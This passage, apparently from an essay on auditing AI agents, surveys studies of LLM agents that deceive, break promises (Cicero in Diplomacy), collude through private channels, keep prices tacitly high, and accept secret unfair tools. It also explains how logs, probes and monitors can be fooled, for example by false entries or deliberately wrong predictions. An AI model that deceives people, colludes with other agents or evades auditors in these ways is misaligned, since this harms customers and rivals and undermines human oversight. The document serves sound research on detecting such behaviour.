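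That wouldn't prove that C lied. In the experiments by Sobotka and colleagues, the probes usually beat the models' answers even though the models had no reason to mislead the researchers. The auditor should first measure how large this difference is in honest agents, and pay attention only when C's is clearly larger. (Probes trained specifically to detect collusion are a separate tool.)

The auditor can also correct the entry to 70% and rerun the order, much as Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right beliefs. If C now refers the order, the wrong entry was probably part of the problem. If it doesn't, C may be ignoring the entry or may have a different goal.

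These tests are harder to use on real agents than in games, mainly because a real agent may have a different goal, whereas in games researchers tell the model what earns points. If A secretly favoured X and could refer orders, it could log an accurate 70% and still let every order through, because it wants B's vote for X to count.

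## Detecting deception with records of intentions and beliefs

Suppose A is lying when it tells C that Y missed three deliveries, because it wants C to vote for X. If A kept a truthful log, its entry for this order would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| A's belief about Y | No missed deliveries |
| Message to C | Y missed three deliveries |
| What A expects C to believe afterwards | Y is unreliable |
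| What A expects C to do | Vote for X |

Deception is the strongest case for explicit models of other agents because an auditor could prove it just by comparing the first and third rows. A and B can collude by following a fixed rule, without modeling each other, but A can't set out to deceive C without some idea of what C will believe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces this point to a 1983 paper by Wimmer and colleagues, who noted that a deceiver has to make the other's false belief a sub-goal of its plan.

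But A could write a false entry, as in any log. A record of intentions is more trustworthy if the agent's own program needs it to act, because a false entry would spoil the agent's plan. Meta's Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy in 2022, had a record of this kind. Its makers described Cicero as largely honest, but critics said it lied, and outside researchers later tested it.

### How Cicero turned plans into messages

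In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their orders simultaneously. Players need allies, because one player's units can support another's, but nothing binds them to their promises.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Cicero combined a language model with a planner. The two parts communicated through "intents". An intent is a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is talking to, so half of every intent is about another agent. Cicero went through these steps:

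1. It predicted what each player would do, using the board and its conversation with that player.
2. It chose its own best move against those predictions, with a small bonus for moves that fitted what it had said.
3. It looked at the moves its partner might plausibly make and picked the one that was best for Cicero.
4. It gave both moves to the language model, which wrote a message to match them.
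5. It filtered out messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or weakened its own position, for example by revealing an attack.

Cicero recomputed its intents every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest one at the end of the turn.

The first step shows how Cicero dealt with other players' lies. It started from τ, the probability that a human player would make a given move after such a conversation, and adjusted it by Q, the move's value to that player:

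P(move) ∝ τ(move) × exp(Q(move) / λ)

Suppose England promises to withdraw a fleet. Suppose also that people who write such a message withdraw 90% of the time and attack 10%, but that attacking would be worth 1 point more to England than withdrawing. If λ is 5, Cicero predicts a 12% chance of an attack. If λ is 0.5, the chance rises to 45%. Cicero could therefore lower the predicted chance that a promise will be kept without classifying the message as a lie. The real planner repeats this calculation, because the value of each move depends on what everyone else does.

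Cicero used a smaller λ when choosing its own moves than when predicting those of other players, so the conversation influenced its predictions more than its own moves.

Bakhtin and colleagues took several steps to make Cicero's messages match its plans. They labeled the training messages with intents using a model trained only on games in which players seemed truthful about their orders. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan. On a separate test set, the filter for contradictions caught 65% of the messages it should have and removed 24% of all messages. If these figures held during play, about 3% of the messages Cicero sent would still have contradicted its plan.

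An auditor reading Cicero's intents would also need the planner's predictions. The partner's half of an intent is a move that would help Cicero and that it rates as plausible, which may not be the move it rates most likely. Neither the intents nor the predictions explicitly record what the partner will believe, though the predictions partly reflect what players know. When Cicero planned a secret attack with an ally, for example, its prediction for the victim accounted for the victim not knowing about the plan.

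### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. One of them, Mike Lewis, went further and said that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through the game transcripts and disagreed. They found cases such as these:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England there, and reported back to Germany that they were ready to attack.
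- It agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- Playing Austria, it attacked Russia after making a non-aggression agreement.
- After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues argue that an honest commitment has two requirements. The speaker must mean it when making it and must then keep it. Cicero's design mainly addressed the first requirement. Each message was supposed to match Cicero's current plan, but Cicero could change that plan a moment later without having to tell anyone.

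Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had planned the attack with Germany before it reassured England. This is persuasive but not quite conclusive, because Cicero could have switched to defending England when it wrote to England, then switched back. The intents computed at each message would show which happened. If Cicero was planning the attack when it wrote to England, the message contradicted the plan and the filter failed. If it was planning to defend England, the message was accurate when sent, and the plan changed a few minutes later.

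England is equally misled in both cases, so a rule that compares each message only with the sender's plan at the time would be too weak. An agent that drops a plan it has promised to carry out should also have to tell whoever is relying on the promise. This requirement resembles Singh's proposal to treat messages as public commitments, and an auditor could check compliance from the plans and messages alone.

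Park and colleagues avoid the question of what Cicero believed by defining deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't require the AI system to literally have beliefs or goals. An auditor using it needs to show a pattern in the agent's behaviour, and the intents are useful supporting evidence.

A different limit is that a record of intentions can only expose lies about what it covers. Cicero's intents contained only moves, so none could have contradicted the girlfriend lie, which was about a phone call. Similarly, a record of A's planned votes would not expose a lie about Y's deliveries.

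### Comparing promises with moves

Park and colleagues chose striking examples, which can't show how often Cicero misled people. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues collected 27,665 messages from 24 games between Cicero and people who knew they were playing against a bot. Cicero won 20 of the games.

The researchers used a parser to translate each message into a logical form, such as "Germany moves its fleet to Sweden". They counted a broken commitment whenever a player promised a move, or agreed to another player's request for one, and didn't include it in the final orders. The human players also marked the lies in their own messages and the suspected lies in messages they received.

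| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments per message | Share that recipients thought were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a human | 0.8% | 14.4% |
| Human to a human | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | – |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. They were also bad at detecting each other's lies. They marked 162 messages as lies, but only five of those were among the 45 actual lies.

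These rates are rough because only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real (a precision of 0.51), and it found 71% of the real ones. It also missed promises that didn't mention a specific move, such as an insincere agreement to form an alliance. Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception because it still misleads the listener, so their figures don't separate lies from changes of mind.

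The players' own labels are the best evidence here for keeping records of intentions. People marked 318 of their messages as lies, but comparing their promises with their moves flagged only 98 broken commitments. An auditor who looked only at promises and moves would have missed most of the lies. However, unlike a colluding agent, the players had no reason to hide their lies when labeling messages.

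Cicero's words may also have mattered less than its critics assumed. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which was within the margin of error. Playing France instead of a middling country added 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told Lee in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* that Cicero mostly repeated what Diplomacy players had said before and that its messages didn't reflect what it was doing. If so, some of its false promises may have been stock phrases and not part of a plan to mislead. Lewis's claim was still too strong, because the system had no reliable way to make Cicero keep its promises.

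### Detecting a deceptive offer from outside

An auditor can also check whether an agent would gain by using an offer as a trick. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector, CTRL-D, that does this for Diplomacy. It translates a proposal into logical form. It then uses Cicero's value function, which estimates how well a player will do after a given set of moves, to compare the outcomes when each side does or doesn't follow the proposal.

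Suppose Austria asks Italy for military support and promises not to attack Italy in return. With made-up values, the possible outcomes are:

| Italy | Austria | Value to Italy | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the proposal | Keeps its promise | 10 | – |
| Keeps to its own plan | Keeps its promise | 7 | – |
| Follows the proposal | Attacks Italy | 4 | 12 |
| Keeps to its own plan | Attacks Italy | – | 8 |

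The detector calculates three scores:

- **Bait** is how much Italy would gain by accepting a sincere offer: 10 − 7 = 3.
- **Switch** is how much Italy would lose if it accepted and Austria broke its promise: 10 − 4 = 6.
- **Edge** is how much Austria would gain from Italy's acceptance if Austria planned to attack anyway: 12 − 8 = 4.

A small neural network combines these scores with a numerical summary of the message's wording and decides whether the message is deceptive.

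Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages between human players, who had labelled 80 of them as lies. It flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies, giving a precision of 95% and a recall of 24%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old LLM, caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies. CTRL-D's true precision is uncertain because the estimate is based on only one false alarm. On a larger set of games from Meta, where human reviewers checked the flagged messages against the senders' moves, its precision was 73%.

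Of the 61 lies CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal that the researchers could put into logical form. These lies were about things other than moves, and included false excuses, pretended loyalty and withheld information. When people corrected the logical forms by hand, recall rose only to 30%. In the one false alarm, Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. This shows that CTRL-D detects suspicious wording and proposals that would be profitable to break, but can't observe the sender's intention.

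Still, the detector caught human deception without a confession, a log or access to anyone's thoughts. This weakens the claim that auditors need explicit other-agent models to detect deception at all. The detector worked partly because everyone in Diplomacy wants supply centres, so the researchers knew what a deceiver would gain. In the purchasing case, A's goal is in dispute, so the auditor could calculate the edge twice, once assuming A wants the lowest cost and once assuming A wants X to win. If A's message about Y's deliveries benefits A only under the second assumption, the auditor has a good reason to check the delivery records.

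### Measuring deception by changes in belief

CTRL-D tests whether a lie would benefit the agent telling it. Mirakhor's Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), instead measures whether deception changes what its targets believe. The agents play Among Us, a game in which most players are crewmates who carry out tasks and one or two are impostors who secretly kill crewmates. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whether to eject someone.

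Mirakhor tested 21 models from seven families in 8,718 games. Just before each discussion and again just before the vote, each agent gave the probability that each other player was an impostor, and said how it was likely to vote. The simulator knew everyone's role and location, so Mirakhor could compare these stated beliefs with the truth. The eight metrics were:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
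| Detection accuracy | How close an agent's suspicions are to the true roles |
| Deceptive efficacy | How much crewmates' suspicion of an impostor falls during a discussion |
| Social influence | How much the other players' voting intentions shift |
| Belief volatility | How much an agent's own suspicions change |
| Consensus within a faction | Whether one side's votes concentrate on a single target |
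| Alibi grounding | How well an agent's claimed locations match its real ones |
| Zero-shot coordination | Whether teammates spread out and support each other's stories without private messages |
| Objective-viability tradeoff | How well an agent combines progress towards its goal with survival |

Deceptive efficacy is the crewmates' average suspicion of the impostor before the discussion minus their average suspicion afterwards. If three crewmates put the chance that a player is the impostor at 20%, 30% and 40% before the discussion, and at 30%, 30% and 60% afterwards, the score is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, meaning that suspicion of the impostor rose.

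All 21 models had negative scores, from −0.167 to −0.005, when they played against copies of themselves. Yet impostors won about 26% of those games. An impostor can win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until time runs out, even if nobody believes what it says. Impostors won about 7% of games with one impostor and 35% or 54% of games with two, depending on the number of crewmates.

Win rates were therefore a poor measure of deception. In games between different models, the correlation between a model's rating as a crewmate and its skill at detecting impostors was 0.81. The correlation between its rating as an impostor and its deceptive efficacy was only 0.22, compared with 0.47 for the metric that combines progress and survival. Two more sophisticated rating systems gave similar results for deception. An auditor would make the equivalent mistake by treating X's share of orders as a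 measure of how much A lies.

Mirakhor describes the relation between impostors' win rates and deceptive efficacy as essentially flat in games between copies of the same model, but the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.65. That doesn't necessarily contradict the main result, because games between different models are the fairer test. A model that is bad at detecting impostors will look good at deceiving its own copies.

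The negative scores also don't show that the models can't deceive. The simulator checked players' claims about their locations against its own log and warned listeners when it found a lie. Honest agents in a real system usually can't count on such warnings. Deceptive efficacy also doesn't account for what would have happened if the impostor had stayed silent. Suppose the evidence alone would have raised suspicion from 20% to 70%, but the impostor's lies kept it to 40%. The score would be −0.20 even though the lies reduced suspicion by 30 percentage points.

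Mirakhor checked whether the stated beliefs were trustworthy by testing their calibration. Mirakhor sorted the predictions into 15 ranges and averaged the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, counting ranges with more predictions more heavily. For 11 models with available weights, Mirakhor also asked whether a player was the impostor and used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as a second estimate.

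In games between different models, the average gap for each model's stated beliefs was between 0.005 and 0.018. Small gaps were easy to achieve here because only about 2–6% of the players in those predictions were impostors. For many of the models, an agent that always answered "0%" would have had a gap of only about 0.02. The games between copies are a harder test, since about 29% of the players in those predictions were impostors, and the gaps for stated beliefs there ranged from 0.017 to 0.182. Mirakhor blames small samples, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the three models with the most predictions had the three largest gaps.

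A bigger problem for auditing is that Mirakhor checked calibration only for crewmates, who had no reason to lie about whom they suspected. A company could use this method to find out whether C's beliefs about A and B are reliable, but it would learn little about the reliability of A's beliefs.

Impostors did keep a useful record of a different kind. The simulator required each one to write a "Deception Goal" that included its current alibi, the player it wanted to frame and the player it planned to kill. This is almost exactly the truthful log an auditor would want from A. But the game had told the impostors to deceive, and the simulator suggested alibis and lies to them. It doesn't follow that an agent would write such an entry if it expected an auditor to punish it.

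WOLF, a test based on the similar game Werewolf, relies on deceivers' reports even more directly. According to *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), agents playing werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of turns, and the other players' overall accuracy at detecting deception was about 52%. Both figures use the speakers' own reports of their honesty as the truth, so both are wrong if the werewolves misreported it.

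Deception without false statements would be even harder for an auditor to prove. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 1,100 other games of Among Us and found that agents mostly deceived by being evasive and seldom lied outright. They deceived more under social pressure, but it rarely helped them win. If A tells C "I'd want to be careful about Y's deliveries", the auditor can't show that the sentence is false.

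### Building explicit models of the other players

The Among Us agents had to state their beliefs so that a researcher could measure them. In *LLM-Based Explicit Models of Opponents for Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Zhang and Lu (2025) instead built explicit models of other agents to help an agent play. Their system, Explicit Models of Opponents (EMO), keeps a separate model of each opponent. They tested it with GPT-4 in two games of hidden information, Avalon and Who is the Undercover. In the second, four players receive the same word, such as "manga", and the fifth, who is undercover, receives a slightly different one, such as "animation". No player knows at first whether they are undercover. The players describe their words and then vote on who is undercover.

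After an opponent speaks, EMO predicts that player's hidden role and possible words, criticises its prediction and revises it. A central validator then compares the predictions for all opponents. In one example, the separate models labelled two players as undercover, which the rules don't allow, so the validator had one of them checked again. Finally, it summarises the predictions for the part of the agent that chooses actions.

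Yu and colleagues report that EMO significantly improved agents' decisions compared with approaches that use a single model for all opponents. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found in *SOM* that an explicit model of how opponents' observations lead to their actions improved both predictions and play. If these gains carry over to other tasks, some developers may build explicit models without a legal requirement. The separate models would also help an auditor locate a mistake. If C wrongly trusted A, the auditor could see whether C's model of A was wrong from the start or whether the validator changed it. However, a validator can only make the models consistent with the rules and the available evidence. If A and B tell the same lie, C's models of them may agree and still be wrong.

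*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a record made for auditors. In its version of Werewolf, a program outside the LLMs estimates each player's role from events such as claims and votes. The program stores every change to these estimates and compares the action they suggest with what the agent does. A werewolf can influence the estimates through what it says and does in the game, but it can't write a false entry directly.

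In 200 pairs of games, the villagers' side won 39.0% of the time when the agents were given the estimates and 20.5% when they weren't. But consistency between the agents' actions and the estimates was only about 0.21. More surprisingly, the villagers' side benefited more when only the werewolves had the estimates than when only the villagers' side did. Gao and colleagues therefore don't attribute the improvement to the content of the estimates, and they leave the cause open.

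They also warn against treating every departure from the estimates as misconduct. An agent may be making a mistake, responding sensibly to something in the conversation that the program missed, or deceiving the others on purpose. Gao and colleagues leave automatic sorting of these cases to future work, so a person would still have to review them, and a consistency of 0.21 would make that a lot of work.

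### Would the requirement make agents better at deceiving?

Requiring agents to model each other could make them better at deception. If A has to work out what C believes, A may also work out which lie C would accept. Two findings support this worry. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes research in which GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. In a game called Hoodwinked, killers played by GPT-4 avoided being caught more often than killers played by smaller models. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of modelling others, because GPT-4 was also better than the other models at most tasks.

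*Readable Minds* (2026) gives more direct evidence. In long sessions of poker, only LLM agents with persistent memory developed sophisticated models of their opponents, and only those agents used their models to deceive. But the experiment also supports the main reply to the objection, because nobody had trained or told the agents to model their opponents. If capable agents do this anyway, not requiring explicit models won't prevent deception and will only make the models harder for an auditor to read.

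The reply is strong but incomplete, because writing down a model of another agent may improve it. EMO made agents play better, and the undercover player in one of its games wins by avoiding detection. Having to predict an opponent's move also helped GPT-4.1 in the inspection game. But in Gao and colleagues' experiment, giving role estimates only to the werewolves didn't appear to help them. The extra risk is probably small for current models that already reason at length about other agents, but it may be larger for simpler agents that otherwise wouldn't model them.

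Companies could reduce the risk by keeping the record away from the agent that acts. MafiaScope, another system that *Confident at the moment of action* describes, asks agents about their beliefs after each public statement in the game Mafia. It questions a copy of the agent's context, and the answers never return to the game. An auditor could question a copy of A in the same way without helping A plan its next message. But A's program wouldn't need the answers to act, so they would lack the main advantage of Cicero's intents. The auditor would have to compare the answers with A's later behaviour, or look for lies with probes on A's activations.

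Keeping agents' records private from one another probably matters more. If A can read in C's records that C doubts A's claims about deliveries unless a second agent confirms them, A knows to ask B to confirm them.

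## Detecting collusion from actions, messages and stated reasoning

Collusion, unlike deception, doesn't require agents to model each other. Agents A and B could each vote for X whenever X bids. An auditor would find no sign of this in their entries on each other's goals, but would still have their votes, messages and payments. Collusion would justify requiring these entries only if they added something to that evidence.

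### Measuring collusion as a shortfall

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, built a framework for auditing teams of agents that are supposed to pursue one shared objective. They write the objective as a sum of smaller scores, each of which depends on the choices of some of the agents:

F(*x*) = f₁(*x*) + f₂(*x*) + … + f_K(*x*)

Here *x* lists every agent's choice. A group of two or more agents counts as collusive if its choices lower F by at least a set amount, compared with the best possible outcome. In practice, the baseline is usually what the same team achieves when nobody colludes.

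In one of their environments, agents divide software tasks among themselves. The score rewards finished and urgent work, subtracts points for each task depending on which agent does it, and penalises duplicates. In a smaller version with made-up numbers, agents A, B and C divide three jobs. Each finished job adds 10 points, and the table shows the points subtracted for each job, depending on which agent does it.

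| | Factory inspection | Invoices | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The best plan is for A to inspect the factory, B to do the invoices and C to update the catalogue. The total cost is 8, so F = 30 − 8 = 22. Suppose A and B privately agree to claim the invoices and the catalogue first, which leaves C with the inspection. The total cost rises to 13 and F falls to 17, a regret of 5. A's cost falls by 2, B's falls by 1 and C's rises by 8.

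An auditor can work this out from the costs and the final choices, without knowing what the agents were thinking. Who gained also matters, because careless agents would sometimes make mistakes that hurt themselves, so a long run of mistakes that all favour A and B is suspicious. Nakamura and colleagues measure this with the "coalition advantage". They calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice, then subtract the coalition members' average from everyone else's. If the outsiders could have gained 6 on average and the members only 1, the advantage is 5.

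A log could help if A then says it thought C was quick at inspections. If A logged C's cost as 9 before the jobs were shared out, that excuse fails. If A logged it as 3, A may have made an honest mistake or prepared the excuse in advance, and the auditor would have to check what C had told A.

Collusion doesn't always lower the total reward, however. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to favour themselves without reducing the total reward. When the coalition included the agent that allocated shared supplies, it usually gained an advantage while overall regret stayed about as low as in honest teams, so an audit of the total reward alone would have missed the collusion.

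### Giving two agents a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether agents would collude if they had the chance. In the control runs, all the agents talked on one public channel. In the test runs, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, but their instructions were the same and didn't hint that they should collude. In a third set of runs, the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward. GPT-5.4 rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

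| Instructions to the pair | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's joint reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

If the channel did nothing, about half of the nineteen models would still show a rise by chance, so eleven is close to what we would expect with no effect. Averaged over all the models, the advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), which is also compatible with no effect. The researchers then picked GPT-4.1 mini, which had shown a large effect, and ran it on 50 random set-ups instead of 10. Its advantage rose significantly, but they describe this result as exploratory because of how they chose the model.

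The collusion rating clearly rose, by 0.51 on average, but it is less clear what the rating measures. In one private message the paper gives as an example, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner choose a different one to avoid duplication, as a good colleague would. The researchers also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk. To check GPT-5.4's ratings, three people rated 36 of the conversations. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-5.4's was 0.67 on whether collusion occurred, and about 0.4 on two more specific questions about influencing or manipulating agents on other channels.

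### When messages and actions disagree

Pairs of Kimi K2 agents planned to collude but gained little from it. To test whether the environment was holding them back, the researchers let them choose their tasks first, but the agents still passed over better tasks. In other runs, colluders tried to influence the rest of the team by claiming authority or trading favours. In the worst cases, this more than doubled the colluders' own regret because both went for the same task.

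An auditor who read only the messages would have blamed such pairs for harm they failed to cause, and missed pairs that gained without saying anything suspicious. Across models, the correlation between the change in advantage and the change in the collusion rating was −0.24, which is not distinguishable from zero. Actions alone aren't enough either, since an auditor can't use them to detect a failed plan that might work next time, or to tell a quiet deal from luck.

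Logged predictions might help auditors find secret deals. Suppose A and C each predict B's vote on 100 orders from the same public information, and A is right 95 times while C is right 60 times. A may have information about B that C lacks, or A and B may run on the same underlying model, which would make B easy for A to predict. To check, the auditor could give the public information to a fresh copy of A, without A's memory. If the copy is right only about 60 times, A's extra knowledge came from something other than the model and the public information, possibly a private channel. Nobody seems to have tried this, and A could defeat it by deliberately logging some wrong predictions.

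Nakamura and colleagues always knew which agents formed the coalition. Without that knowledge, an auditor of 20 agents would have 190 possible pairs to check, and a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about two of them even if every agent were honest. The researchers also tried auditing the private channel and verifying agents' claims. Both significantly reduced collusion, and neither requires agents to record what they think of each other.

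### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Records of other agents should matter more for tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to. Each seller avoids cutting its price because it expects the others to retaliate.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied this in a simulated market with two sellers. Each unit costs a seller 1, and in each round a seller sells

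100 × e^(4(2 − own price)) / (e^(4(2 − own price)) + e^(4(2 − rival's price)) + 1)

units. This formula gives the following profits per round:

| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, where neither seller can earn more by changing only its own price. The second is what a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge. A seller at 1.92 can cut its price to 1.66 and earn 7.3 more in that round. But if its rival then drops to 1.47 and stays there, both sellers end up at the competitive outcome, and the seller that cut first earns 11.4 less in every later round than it did before the cut. Whether the cut is worthwhile therefore depends on what the seller expects its rival to do.

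In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw all recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans and insights for itself to read in the next round. Neither knew the formula or that its rival was an AI, and they couldn't exchange messages. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and never suggested colluding. Prices still rose above the competitive level. They rose most when the researchers repeated the importance of profit in the instructions, and less when they pointed out that lower prices usually sell more. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

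*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker version of the same pattern. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit-focused instructions and in 29% with the other instructions.

### Implanting a worry about price wars

The GPT-4 agents sometimes wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced the agent's notes with a single sentence, such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war", and let the agent set its price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original rounds, a small but clear rise given that the monopoly price is about 0.92 above cost.

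When the researchers repeated the test with sentences about undercutting the competitor, prices fell by 0.038 instead of rising. They deleted the notes both times, so the difference must come from what the sentences said, not from the deletion.

This is the best evidence that an agent's written view of its rival can help cause high prices. But the sentences also told the agent what to do, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that view. A better test would insert only a prediction, such as "The competitor will match any price cut" or "The competitor will ignore any price cut", and let the agent decide for itself what to do.

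The experiment also shows that an auditor might find little by searching agents' ordinary notes. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war. The implanted worry raised prices by 0.058 for agents given the instructions about lower prices, but by only 0.020 for agents given the profit-focused instructions. Fish and colleagues infer that the profit-focused agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, even though they rarely wrote about them. If a rule required agents to record how they expect a rival to react, they would at least have to answer that question in every round.

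### Faithful reasoning from sellers that keep prices high

If collusive agents tend to write reasoning that doesn't match their actions, auditors could use the mismatch to detect collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether collusion and unfaithful reasoning go together. They ran nine models in a two-seller market like Fish and colleagues', and eight of those models in a three-seller version. They scored collusion by profit, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

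Lee and Park measured faithfulness in two ways. For the structural match, another LLM listed the causes that each agent mentioned, such as "my competitor's price affects my price". They then used statistical tests to find which quantities helped to predict later ones, and compared the two lists. A score of 1 is a perfect match. For the intent gap, they used keywords to label each reasoning trace as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They also labelled each price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above and neutral if it was about the same. The gap is 0 when the traces and the prices have the same mix of labels, and its maximum is 1.

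| Model | Collusion, two sellers (published) | Collusion, two sellers (rescaled) | Collusion, three sellers | Structural match, two sellers | Intent gap, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |

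The rescaled column corrects an apparent error in the paper's two-seller benchmarks. No pair of sellers should be able to score above 1, yet the published maximum for a single round is 1.161. The paper lists competitive and monopoly profits of 0.183 and 0.316 per seller, but the demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337 (the figures in the earlier table, divided by 100). The published scores therefore make the two-seller markets look more collusive than they were. The three-seller benchmarks are about right.

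GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what drove its prices, but it still kept them above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model, and its intent gap was small. Across all nine models, collusion had no clear relation to the structural match. This makes sense, because an agent that keeps its price up to avoid a price war can accurately give that as its reason.

Lee and Park conclude that inspecting reasoning can fail in two ways. A regulator who looked for unfaithful reasoning would give GPT-5 a low priority. Anyone who read the Claude models' traces would see their cooperation, but no mismatch would prompt the regulator to read them. The second failure describes Haiku better than Sonnet, which had the second-lowest structural match of the nine models.

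The experiments show that a faithfulness score is a poor way to detect collusion. They don't support the broader claim in the paper's subtitle, that monitoring reasoning cannot detect collusion, because nobody tested a monitor that had been told to look for it. None of the open-weight models' traces contained cooperative language, and most of those models priced below the competitive level, so even a keyword search might have done fairly well. It would have missed Mistral 7B, which priced slightly above the competitive level with three sellers. The intent gap is also a crude measure. Two sellers that both charge 1.92 in every round count as neutral, so a perfectly stable cartel that wrote bland traces would have no gap.

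An auditor can't detect collusion just by checking whether the entries in a required log are true. An entry such as "The rival will retaliate if I cut my price" may be accurate and may be the agent's real reason for its price, even though customers pay too much.

### Different sellers, weaker collusion

Expecting retaliation restrains a seller only if it cares about future profits. Economists measure this patience with a discount factor, which is the value of a unit of profit in the next round relative to one now. With the profits in the earlier table, a seller that expects permanent retaliation should keep its price at 1.92 only if its discount factor is at least 7.3 / (41.0 − 22.3) = 0.39. A less patient seller will cut its price even if it predicts its rival's reaction perfectly.

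Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, varying one difference between the sellers at a time.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM agent | 10% |
| Two LLM agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
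| A patient LLM agent and a simpler learning program (Q-learning) | 2% or 8% |
| A larger and a smaller LLM agent, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |

The simpler program raised prices by 2% when its strategy was fixed and by 8% when it kept learning. Keppo and colleagues think it couldn't interpret the LLM agent's attempts to cooperate through prices. When the models differed in size, the larger one led and the smaller one followed, so the difference didn't help customers.

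An auditor could learn a lot about the risk of collusion from how many sellers there are, what software they use, what data they see and how far ahead they are told to plan. Companies' deployment records should contain this information. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning led to them, and that measuring outcomes is the only workable method for now. Their argument is persuasive for deciding whether there is a problem, but less helpful to a company deciding which agent to change, and how. If the patient agent expects retaliation, for example, the company could test whether a different instruction removes that expectation or only stops the agent from mentioning it.

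### Accepting a secret advantage

The sellers had no private way to communicate. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would accept one. Their agents played a bluffing card game and a game about managing a shared resource. Before playing, an agent could accept or refuse a secret tool, which was either a channel to one other player or strategic hints for the two of them. The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the others, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

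Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged in its explanations that the tools were unfair but accepted them anyway for the advantage. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5 72B always refused. When the offer described the same channel neutrally, Claude accepted it every time and Qwen 58% of the time. An auditor who tested only with an openly unfair offer would have cleared both models.

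The tools also changed how agents played. In the card game, a player can challenge another's claim about the cards it has put down. Two small open-weight models challenged claims 98% of the time before they shared a secret channel and 31% of the time afterward. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The messages explained the drop in challenges, so an auditor with both the messages and the actions would have had a strong case for collusion without any record of what the agents thought about each other.

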